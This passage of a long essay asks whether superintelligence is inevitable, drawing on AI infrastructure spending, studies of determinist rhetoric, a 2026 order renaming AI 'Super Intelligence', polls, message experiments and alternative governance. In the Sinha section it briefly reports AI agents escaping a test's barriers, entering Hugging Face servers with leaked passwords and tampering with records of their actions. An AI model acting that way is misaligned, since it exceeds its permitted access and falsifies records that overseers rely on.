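| Chance of success | Investors expect nobody to join | Investors expect everyone to join |
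|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2s | nobody joins, chance 0.1 | nobody joins, chance 0.1 |
| 0.1 + 0.6s | nobody joins, chance 0.1 | everyone joins, chance 0.7 |
| 0.5 + 0.2s | everyone joins, chance 0.7 | everyone joins, chance 0.7 |

Believers in inevitability usually think superintelligence will attract investors whatever anyone says about it. Critics who speak of "manufactured" inevitability must think confident talk can determine whether investors fund it.

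Political decisions could stop investment even in the easy technology. If a tax or legal restriction made joining profitable only when the chance was above 0.8, nobody would invest in any of the three technologies, because the chance never exceeds 0.7. Investment therefore depends partly on the expectation that no such law will ever pass.

### What the spending of 2026 makes hard to reverse

Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the big technology companies' spending at over $1 trillion by July, with $745 billion expected in 2026 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

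凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Bloomberg's figures, divides the commitments into about $1.3 trillion for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, and almost half of that is for data centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years.

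The total is not a budget for superintelligence, since it includes some of Meta's consumer gadgets and the fees that Alphabet and Amazon pay to license content. Most of the data centres could also run office assistants, search engines and medical software. The total excludes leases already in force and existing debts, so the companies' full obligations are larger.

Commitments like these make a change of mind less likely to have any effect. In the investor example, suppose that contracts already bind 60 per cent of the investors. The chance of success is then at least 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46. Joining is therefore worthwhile for the remaining investors even if each expects none of the others to join, so pessimism can no longer stop the project.

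Something similar happens inside a company. A firm would not start a $100 billion project that it expected to bring in only $70 billion. But if it had already committed $60 billion that it could not recover, it would finish the project, because finishing would cost $40 billion and bring in $70 billion. By then, a forecast that would have kept the firm from starting the project would not make it stop.

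The commitments also give people an interest in continuing. Builders, power companies, lenders and towns that expect tax revenue would all lose from a sudden halt, and many would lobby against it. This makes a ban politically harder to pass each year, even though contracts between companies cannot prevent a legislature from passing one.

Some of the spending is easier to undo than it looks from the total. A building may last for decades, but companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years and have to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. If a government restricted future chip purchases, existing data centres could keep serving customers while their capacity to train record-breaking models gradually fell behind.

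The companies also depend more on other people's confidence than they used to. Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable firms, now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle started doing so earlier and expects to continue until 2028. It plans to rely partly on financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers, so they have to believe in the future of AI too. Finn writes that "the singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." He thinks the enterprise is brittle because so many people have to keep imagining the same future. He may underestimate how much of it now rests on contracts, which still bind people after they stop believing in that future.

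### Promised technologies that failed anyway

Expectations can attract investment and set off a race between countries without being fulfilled. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason and converse in ordinary language. The announcement alarmed other countries, and the United States and Britain started large programmes partly in response. But the Japanese researchers chose to build specialised machines for logical reasoning, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones, so the project ended with almost no commercial use.

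Machines that translate and converse arrived decades later, mostly through neural networks, which were not the project's main approach. Someone who believes that inventions arrive in a fixed order could count this as a success, even though an investor who had trusted the original date and design would have lost the money.

More recently, in 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta after the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that its leaders expected people to work and socialise in. By the end of 2025 the division responsible for it had lost more than $70 billion, and few people spent their working day in a virtual-reality headset.

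Both projects may have been like the investor example's hard technology, whose chance of success is at most 0.3. If investors mistake the hard technology for the original one, all of them join and it still fails seven times in ten. The loss can also make investors less willing to fund better ideas. Funding for AI fell sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after several years of overconfident promises about programs that would imitate human experts.

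These failures are good evidence that confident predictions don't always fulfil themselves. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence will disappoint, because AI in 2026, unlike the metaverse, has paying customers and results that improve from month to month.

### Determinism in strategies and executives' essays

Governments also make predictions when they ask for money. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. According to a summary in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The strategies typically called AI revolutionary, placed it in a long history of technical progress and described it as something society needs. The governments used uncertainty about AI's future as a reason for political leadership.

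The four countries nevertheless made different plans, in line with their own politics and economies. Governments that share a belief that AI is coming can evidently still disagree widely about what to do with it. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a "lock-in", in which investments must earn returns and promises must be kept, and the 30-year leases fit that description well.

However, strategy documents are unlikely to express doubt, because officials write them to justify a programme, and a ministry that thought AI might come to nothing would probably not publish one. The study shows how four governments defended their plans, which may differ from why they adopted them. It also concerns AI in general, so the word "inevitable" does not necessarily mean that anyone expected superintelligence.

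Disagreement is easier to find among people who comment on a draft law. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a 2023 study by Bakiner of 302 submissions on the European Union's draft AI Act. The responding groups disagreed about whether law can or should guide technology at all, and many disagreed with the legislators about how oversight should work.

Executives have more to gain from a confident forecast than officials do. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, identified 19 people with great power over AI, including company chiefs and venture capitalists, and collected 32 texts by them. The analysis covers 14 of these texts, from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that showed excessive faith in technology and sentences that challenged it, counting the more forceful ones twice. Each text's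 score is its total for excessive faith minus its total for challenges, adjusted for length.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a much better or even utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. All except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged risks, but Pérez-Urbina found that each of those 13 texts then managed, justified or resolved the risks in a way that preserved faith in technology.

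At most ten of the texts combine utopia with inevitability, and the true number could be much lower, because one label covers every sentence that presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. If a historian wrote that steam engines were the main cause of economic growth in the nineteenth century, the sentence would get that label even though the historian hadn't claimed that anything was inevitable.

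The executives also disagreed with one another. Amodei's speech to the 2023 AI Safety Summit was strongly critical by this measure, while Andreessen's two texts were extremely enthusiastic. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai, for example, moved from a balanced article favouring regulation in 2020 to strong enthusiasm in 2025. But two texts per person are too few to establish a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that the occasion and the audience may explain the difference. The selection rules also excluded social media posts and speeches not published as articles, which left out Elon Musk.

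Pérez-Urbina mostly considers what influenced the executives' language, and doesn't claim that the language changed public policy. The paper suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China made the language more enthusiastic. Those developments could have made governments more enthusiastic too, so even a perfect match between the executives' essays and later laws would not show that the essays caused the laws.

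### Whether a call to halt can be fatalistic

Oldenburg and Papyshev also compared one text from each of three camps. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) to represent people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto to represent accelerationists, and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy to represent critics of AI's present harms. They asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values count, what part science plays, and how much people can still change that future.

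They found determinism in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. In their reading, MIRI regards catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic action, and Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity. DAIR openly rejects determinism, but they think it adopts another form of it by expecting AI to reinforce inequality unless communities organise against it.

One text is a small sample of any camp, and the three texts are different kinds of document. DAIR's describes how the research institute wants to work, so it is a poor guide to what the institute predicts.

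The description of MIRI as "explicitly fatalistic" is the least convincing part of the study. A fatalist believes the outcome will be the same whatever people do, but MIRI asks governments for a halt because it thinks a halt would prevent the catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without treatment is not being fatalistic, even if the treatment is unpleasant and the patient seems unlikely to accept it.

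MIRI is a determinist in danah boyd's sense, since it reasons that if people build superintelligence, disaster will almost certainly follow. But MIRI does not treat superintelligence itself as inevitable, since it campaigns on the assumption that people might not build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better objection when they call MIRI's framing binary. A reader offered only a global halt or extinction may overlook partial measures, such as stricter testing or a gradual slowdown. MIRI can reply that partial measures would not be enough. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the machines are, so calling the reply fatalistic doesn't answer it.

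Technology and Society makes a similar charge against Bernie Sanders. He said in an October 2025 video lecture that everybody agrees AI will transform the country, which the magazine took as evidence that he sees AI as an outside force that people can only adapt to. In the same lecture he proposed a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich, and within a year he had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. If every warning about what will happen unless people act counts as determinism, the word no longer distinguishes Sanders from someone who says that voting on AI is useless.

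The same breadth weakens Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument about law. They see a "subtle determinism" in the AI Act, because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in Joe Biden's 2023 order, because it set duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would prefer continuous monitoring of how systems perform in use. Yet policymakers can set rules in advance without believing that they know how AI will develop. The AI Act lets the European Commission add to the list of high-risk uses and requires companies to monitor those systems after selling them, and Biden's order required officials to keep its threshold up to date.

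Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and recommend interviews to find out. Without such evidence, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law could mean that the manifesto influenced the legislators, that the legislators already had the same worries, or that the researchers found a resemblance because they were looking for one.

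### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the existing name. "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that made the new term official.

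Under the order, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They "will not acknowledge" the old term wherever the rule applies, according to a passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Existing laws, contracts and grants keep their wording.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order's new term has the same legal definition as AI. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes email spam filters. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

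Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the usual sense of the word, and people disagree about whether anyone should, but in the government's sense it has existed for decades. A citizen who hears that agencies already use Super Intelligence could reasonably conclude that the decision whether to build it has already been made. A politician could also make a proposal to ban superintelligence sound like a proposal to ban hospital software. The order doesn't create this confusion in law, because a bill can define its own terms, but it makes the public argument harder to follow.

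Besides causing confusion, the order contains a forecast. According to its text, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the change as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

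It is too early to say whether the rebranding has worked. The administration had favoured rapid development from the start, so at least that part of its policy came before the name. In early December the State Department and the Department of Energy were still using both terms, sometimes on the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too, except for models near or at the level of real superintelligence. Trump called people who use the old term "the enemy", though he also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people should be a little careful.

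The day before Trump signed the order, Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and misleads lawmakers. Sinha also argued that people who expect a machine utopia and people who fear rogue superintelligence rely on the same broken metaphors. The old name, "artificial intelligence", also described what people hoped to build. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 request for money to hold a summer workshop. McCarthy chose it largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, the better-known study of control and communication in machines and animals. The government has now replaced it, 71 years later, with a more ambitious name.

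Sinha is less persuasive about what the machines can do. The essay describes a language model as a text-prediction engine with no concept of truth, but a system that proves famous conjectures is powerful whether or not it has such a concept. In 2026, AI agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked passwords to enter the servers of the company Hugging Face, and tampered with the records of what they had done. Sinha also objects to the way people described this incident. Headlines about "rogue" agents can distract readers from asking who designed the test and who left the passwords exposed. But a plain description of the incident is alarming too, and a legislator could write a sensible rule from it without using the word "superintelligence".

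## What the public thinks and what experiments on AI messages show

Critics of the inevitability claim predict that people will stop trying to influence superintelligence if they hear that it will come whatever they do. The evidence so far goes against the simplest version of this prediction, in which the public has already given up. But no published experiment appears to have tested the prediction directly on AI.

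### Most Americans want AI slowed down

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

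Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gives more detail on what people want done about AI. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Some 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When respondents were offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

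Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between 17 February and 20 March, in which 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Among the few who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 per cent said the same.

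The share of Americans who describe themselves as angry about AI also rose, from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). This is probably not a sign of growing resignation, although people can be angry about something they feel powerless to change.

Telling a pollster that AI should slow down is easy, however, and few people seem ready to vote on the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. About 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Indifference is only one possible explanation. Some of these voters may think extinction is centuries away, or worry more about next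 month's rent. Others may think that no politician could do anything about it, which is what the critics would expect. The two percentages don't show how many voters hold each view.

### Expecting superintelligence and objecting to it

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll that comes closest to asking about inevitability. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that closely matches the usual definition of superintelligence. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 67 per cent expected people to develop it and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it.

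According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. This figure and the 67 per cent who expected superhuman AI add up to 131, so at least 31 per cent of respondents must have held both views.

Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 77 per cent expected superhuman AI and 72 per cent objected to developing it under current conditions, compared with 54 and 49 per cent of low scorers. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI, at 59 per cent, and unusually supportive of unrestricted development. In both comparisons, the group more likely to expect superhuman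 AI was also more likely to want its development restricted.

This is the opposite of what the critics predict, but it is only a correlation. Knowing more about AI could make people both more convinced that superintelligence is coming and more afraid of it. The high scorers might object even more strongly, or do more about it, if they thought superintelligence was avoidable.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and the wording of its survey may have affected the answers. Respondents were told that companies had announced their intention to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow quickly once machines matched human experts. Both statements could have raised the share who expected it. The 23 per cent who expected something to prevent it also included people thinking of technical obstacles rather than governments.

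A larger problem is that the 67 per cent would include anyone who believed Congress could easily ban superhuman AI but never would. None of these pollsters asked whether superintelligence would arrive whatever people decided, or whether citizens could affect it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as seeing AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", but that is the commentator's phrase, and no respondent was asked about it.

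### Wanting rules and expecting them to work

Most Americans want AI regulated, but most also doubt that regulation will succeed. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy will make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. Forty-seven per cent answered "probably will not" and another 20 per cent "certainly will not".

In Fox News polls, only 39 per cent of voters in 2023 and 36 per cent in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, although RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as growing doubt.

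Doubt about the government is a separate belief from the inevitability claim, and the party breakdowns suggest that people treat it separately. In the CBS News poll, taken while Republicans held the White House, 80 per cent of Democrats but only 47 per cent of Republicans doubted that policy would work. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 65 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans expected superhuman AI. Although the polls took place months apart and covered different questions, the gap between the parties was much larger on government (33 points) than on the technology (2 points).

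Either kind of doubt could keep a voter at home. Someone who thinks politicians are beholden to AI companies might still turn out for a candidate who refuses their money, but someone who thinks nobody can stop the technology has no reason to care which candidate wins. Neither party currently benefits much from the issue. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither.

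Politicians can also want AI regulated while assuming that someone else will do it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, mostly because more Republicans supported it. But 57 per cent of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. That may have been realistic for a township councillor in 2023, but it looks less so now that towns are deciding whether to allow data centres.

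### What political messages do to readers

Polls record opinions people already hold, so to find out what a message does, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A control group read nothing. The others read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects and ended with a promise of suitable policies. Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

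In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved those figures.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Petition that lost most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | pessimistic (−2.3) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | optimistic (−3.4) |
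| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change | none |

The balanced statement made people want more government action but left them less willing to ask for it. Anyone who measured only policy preferences would have wrongly concluded that it had mobilised its readers.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than these results. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced one mostly reduced support for the pro-AI petition, so it did little to weaken resistance to AI. Only the optimistic statement clearly reduced support for protecting workers from AI. Willingness to sign fell mainly among people who had no definite view of AI beforehand.

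The effects were also small and probably brief. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3 per cent did so on the website. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy preferences.

These results fit the critics' view that optimistic talk about technology can reduce opposition. But the statements differed in how good or bad they made the future sound, and the study was not designed to vary whether they presented that future as something people could change. The politician's promise to deal with the matter might also have made a petition seem unnecessary.

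Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested a different worry, that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. In three experiments published in 2025, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that concern about one risk reduces a person's concern about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether the same warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which could happen because ministries have limited budgets.

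Messages about AI's environmental impact can change people's beliefs more than their policy preferences. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about how AI saves energy, a short text about how much it consumes, or nothing to read. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, from an average of 42 in the control group.

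Support for regulation fell by 4 points after the positive text, but the drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even though Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Their abstract still lists lower support for regulation as an effect of positive messages. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

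### Learning to like what seems certain

Psychologists have tested how people's views of an outcome change when it seems more or less certain, though not with AI. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost ran the classic study just before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave voters different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, then asked how desirable each presidency would be. Committed voters rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. Voters without a strong preference did not. Kay, Jimenez and Jost concluded that people rationalise an outcome in advance when they care about it and expect to have to live with it.

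Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found in 2012 that a little doubt about whether a restriction will take effect can turn people against it. They told participants that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Participants who also read that the new limits would definitely take effect liked the idea more than a control group did. Those who read that the limits would probably take effect, but that officials might still vote them down, liked it less than the control group did. People seem to resent a restriction when they might still escape it, but accept it when they can't.

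If the same is true of superintelligence, an executive who persuaded the public that it was certain might win their acceptance, but persuading them that it was 90 per cent likely might provoke a campaign to stop it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over neatly to AI. A government that announces a speed limit has the power to impose it, so people believe the announcement. AI company leaders have much less credibility, since 74 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in them. Most people probably still think there is some chance that superintelligence won't arrive, which would put them in the same position as the participants who resented the speed limit. The rise in anger about AI is consistent with this, although job losses and electricity bills could also explain it. No one has shown, either, that people can persuade themselves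 to like something they think might kill them.

People's acceptance of a change may also depend on whether it has happened yet. In field studies published in 2018, Laurin surveyed people shortly before and after changes they already knew were coming, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and Donald Trump's first inauguration. Attitudes became more favourable once the change had taken effect, which suggests that much of the acceptance comes at that point, although the studies had no randomly chosen control group. Office workers may therefore accept an AI assistant that their employer has already installed and still oppose a superintelligence that nobody has built.

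All of this research on rationalisation measured people's attitudes, but the critics worry mainly about behaviour. A voter can detest the prospect of superintelligence and still not vote because resistance seems useless. The polls make it unlikely that Americans have come to like superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people have given up resisting it.

A simple experiment could directly test whether calling superintelligence inevitable discourages people from acting. Researchers could give two groups the same account of superintelligence, with the same dangers and the same expected date. One version would add that it will arrive whatever governments do, and the other that its arrival depends on laws nobody has passed yet. The researchers would count how many people in each group wrote to their representative. The study would need about 4,300 people in each group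 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 3-point changes that Battiston and colleagues found in willingness to sign a petition, assuming a similar share of people were willing to act. If a smaller study found no difference, the inevitability claim might still discourage people.

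## Other social orders and how they would govern AI

Most Americans want AI slowed down, but many trust neither main party to deal with it. People who hold both views have little to vote for. Some critics of the inevitability claim therefore describe other ways of running AI, with different owners, decision-makers and reasons for building things.

### Why a choice needs a second option

A political choice exists only when someone can describe an alternative. Nineteenth-century employers could answer decades of complaints about fourteen-hour shifts with sympathy alone. A demand for an eight-hour day was harder to deflect because they had to accept or refuse it.

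The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis argued in 1975 that people overlook such options because they forget that every society invents its own institutions. He thought most societies credit their institutions to something outside themselves, such as a god, nature or the laws of history. The claim that "technology requires it" fits this pattern well. The sociologist Ruth Levitas recommends utopia as a method for breaking the habit. Someone describes a different society in enough detail for others to find its faults, then revises the description.

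Designers of computing systems usually don't state their vision of a good society, which makes it hard to dispute. Mitra (2024) makes this complaint about search engines in *Search and Society* and quotes Ursula Le Guin's remark that "the way things are is not permanent, not universal, not necessary". Mitra also asks researchers for a theory of change, in which a group states its long-term goal and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Many alternatives to superintelligence have an attractive goal but lack these steps.

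Dale Carrico, the rhetoric scholar who warned progressives against allying with transhumanists, objects to the terms people usually use in this argument. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) argues that there is no technology in general, only particular tools that help some people and not others, so nobody can sensibly be for or against all of them. Progress likewise has to be progress towards something. If a school raises exam results by cutting out discussion, it has improved its pupils by one standard and harmed them by another, and calling the change an "enhancement" hides the disagreement.

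Carrico's main contrast is between "futurity" and "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many people with different interests are still arguing and acting, and none of them can know what will come of it. He takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who thought every newcomer to the world can start something nobody expected. The Future is a single picture that some people draw from their own hopes and fears and then present as everyone's destination.

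Carrico's example was the belief that Moore's law would deliver superintelligence. He joked that it would do so no sooner than a growing pile of sand would, a comparison that looks much weaker now that more computing power has brought such large gains in AI. The contrast between destiny and political choice still holds, because people can agree that a machine is feasible and disagree about whether to build it.

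Carrico's view of the future is difficult to put to a vote. He says that nobody can describe futurity, only live it, but voters need particular proposals to choose between. He even distrusts planners who offer four scenarios instead of one, because established organisations choose the scenarios. He is right to ask who chooses them, but if other people are to propose some of the alternatives, they will have to describe particular futures too.

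### Utopians on both sides

Transhumanists have often imagined other social orders. In his 1973 manifesto *Upwingers*, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary argued that left and right both accept the human condition and disagree only about how to make it bearable. His "up" wing would accept no limit as permanent, including death. Before he died in 2000, he renamed himself FM-2030, after the year he hoped to turn 100.

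By 2014, Thomas writes in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, two other transhumanists, Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, were using "up" for people willing to take technological risks and "down" for the cautious and environmentally minded. Thomas finds up-wing ideas among technology billionaires allied with the American right, although the up wing claimed to have left the old politics behind. One of these billionaires, Peter Thiel, has described a "deadly race between politics and technology". Thomas sides with the down wing, which stresses that people depend on one another and on the rest of nature, and that more intelligence will not change this.

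Max More denies that he is a utopian. He says a utopia is a finished state, whereas his "extropia" is endless movement towards a goal that keeps receding. Thomas replies that More's movement still goes in one direction, towards more knowledge and more power. The reply is fair to More, but transhumanists as a group can't be accused of imagining only one future, because they disagree widely about where they are going. Hughes wants a welfare state, the Extropians wanted hardly any state, and David Pearce wants to engineer suffering out of existence.

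The dispute is therefore about whose vision gets funded and written into law. Thomas admits that the down wing has "little purchase" on current politics, and that its theorists are better at describing the world than at prescribing action. Some deliberately keep their ethics vague to avoid dogma, which is an honourable reason but gives legislators nothing to turn into law. Thomas ends by rejecting the choice between up and down, since people can want some technologies and refuse others.

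### Research that begins with a community

DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, tries to change who chooses AI research questions. Gebru launched it in December 2021, a year after Google dismissed her. In a statement quoted in HOLO's *Dr. Timnit Gebru Wants to Bring AI Back Down to Earth*, she said people had come to believe that AI was "both inevitable and beyond our control". In its *Research philosophy*, DAIR promises ways to "refuse, interrogate, and reshape AI systems together". Alex Hanna, its director of research, told Communications of the ACM that the work starts with people the industry has usually excluded, such as disabled people and those on low incomes.

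This work includes both software and organising. Design Observer describes a plan for an "Internet for our Elders" that works by speech, using a translation system called Lesan, for grandparents whose languages the large companies serve badly. DAIR helped data workers in Kenya launch an association that campaigns for better conditions and mental health support. Imagination is one of DAIR's seven principles, and in its *Possible Futures series* it publishes short speculative pieces about technology that people have organised differently. The latest collection, *Possible Futures Volume 6* (2026), contains drawings, poems and prose by participants at a workshop in Portland.

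DAIR began with $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web (2021). Large technology companies expected to spend about 200,000 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026. DAIR's right of refusal also applies only to its own projects, so a community can turn one down but has no such say over a model that OpenAI trains.

Indigenous organisations have gone further in making refusal a rule. O'Sullivan names two, the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which treat data as something a people holds collectively. The Canadian centre promotes four principles: First Nations own the information about their communities, control how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is, and physically possess it.

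Ordinary privacy law relies mostly on individual consent, which can leave a community unprotected. If 500 villagers each agree to share their medical records, a researcher could publish the village's rate of alcoholism even if most of the village would have objected. Collective consent addresses this by letting the village refuse as a group.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, shows what such a community can build and how far its control extends. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of Māori speech in ten days for Te Hiku, which used the recordings to train speech recognition software. It declined to give them to larger companies and wrote a licence requiring any use to benefit Māori. Four years later, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than a thousand hours in Māori. Te Hiku's control over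 its archive did not extend to what a company could do with the language.

### Bargaining over machines at work

The Luddites are the usual example of people who refused a technology. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that they were skilled workers who objected less to the machines than to the few owners who controlled them and took the profits. Parliament had already banned trade unions, so the Luddites had no legal way to negotiate, and in 1812 it made breaking textile machines punishable by death.

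Workers can bargain over AI through their unions. O'Sullivan reports that unions have negotiated clauses on software that manages workers, sought the right to audit it, and started trusts through which workers control data about themselves. The best-known contract comes from Hollywood, where about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 for 148 days. In the settlement, the studios agreed not to make writers use AI and to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. Writers could still use AI with the studio's permission. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

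This is good evidence that organised people can set the terms on which an industry adopts AI. It worked because the studios needed writers. A strike by workers whom a machine could fully replace would cost their employer very little, so workers have most to gain from bargaining before that point. Brookings wants laws as well, with clear rules about how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace a human decision-maker. Laws can also cover people who have no bargaining power.

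A company's own engineers might be able to stop it from training a superintelligence, which a screenwriters' contract cannot do. OpenAI's staff could in principle threaten to quit, as they did to bring back Sam Altman, and this time demand a vote on whether to train a dangerous model. But many of them own shares that would lose value if the company held back.

### Who owns the computers

O'Sullivan also suggests that the public or cooperatives could own important computing resources. Switzerland has tried a public version. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They also published its training methods and data, which excluded websites whose owners had opted out. Hospitals and schools can run Apertus without depending on an American or Chinese company, though it was well behind the best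 commercial models at release.

A cooperative belongs to its workers or users, who normally get one vote each however much money they put in. Some research suggests that worker cooperatives are efficient and survive recessions well. But an investor with $10 billion has little reason to put it into an organisation where it buys only one vote, so cooperatives would struggle to fund the largest data centres. People who want fewer of these data centres may see that as an advantage.

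Public ownership changes who controls AI, but not necessarily how they develop it. A government built the first atomic bomb, and an American administration that wants global dominance in AI could race just as hard with a national laboratory as it does with private companies.

### A French assembly and a mobile network

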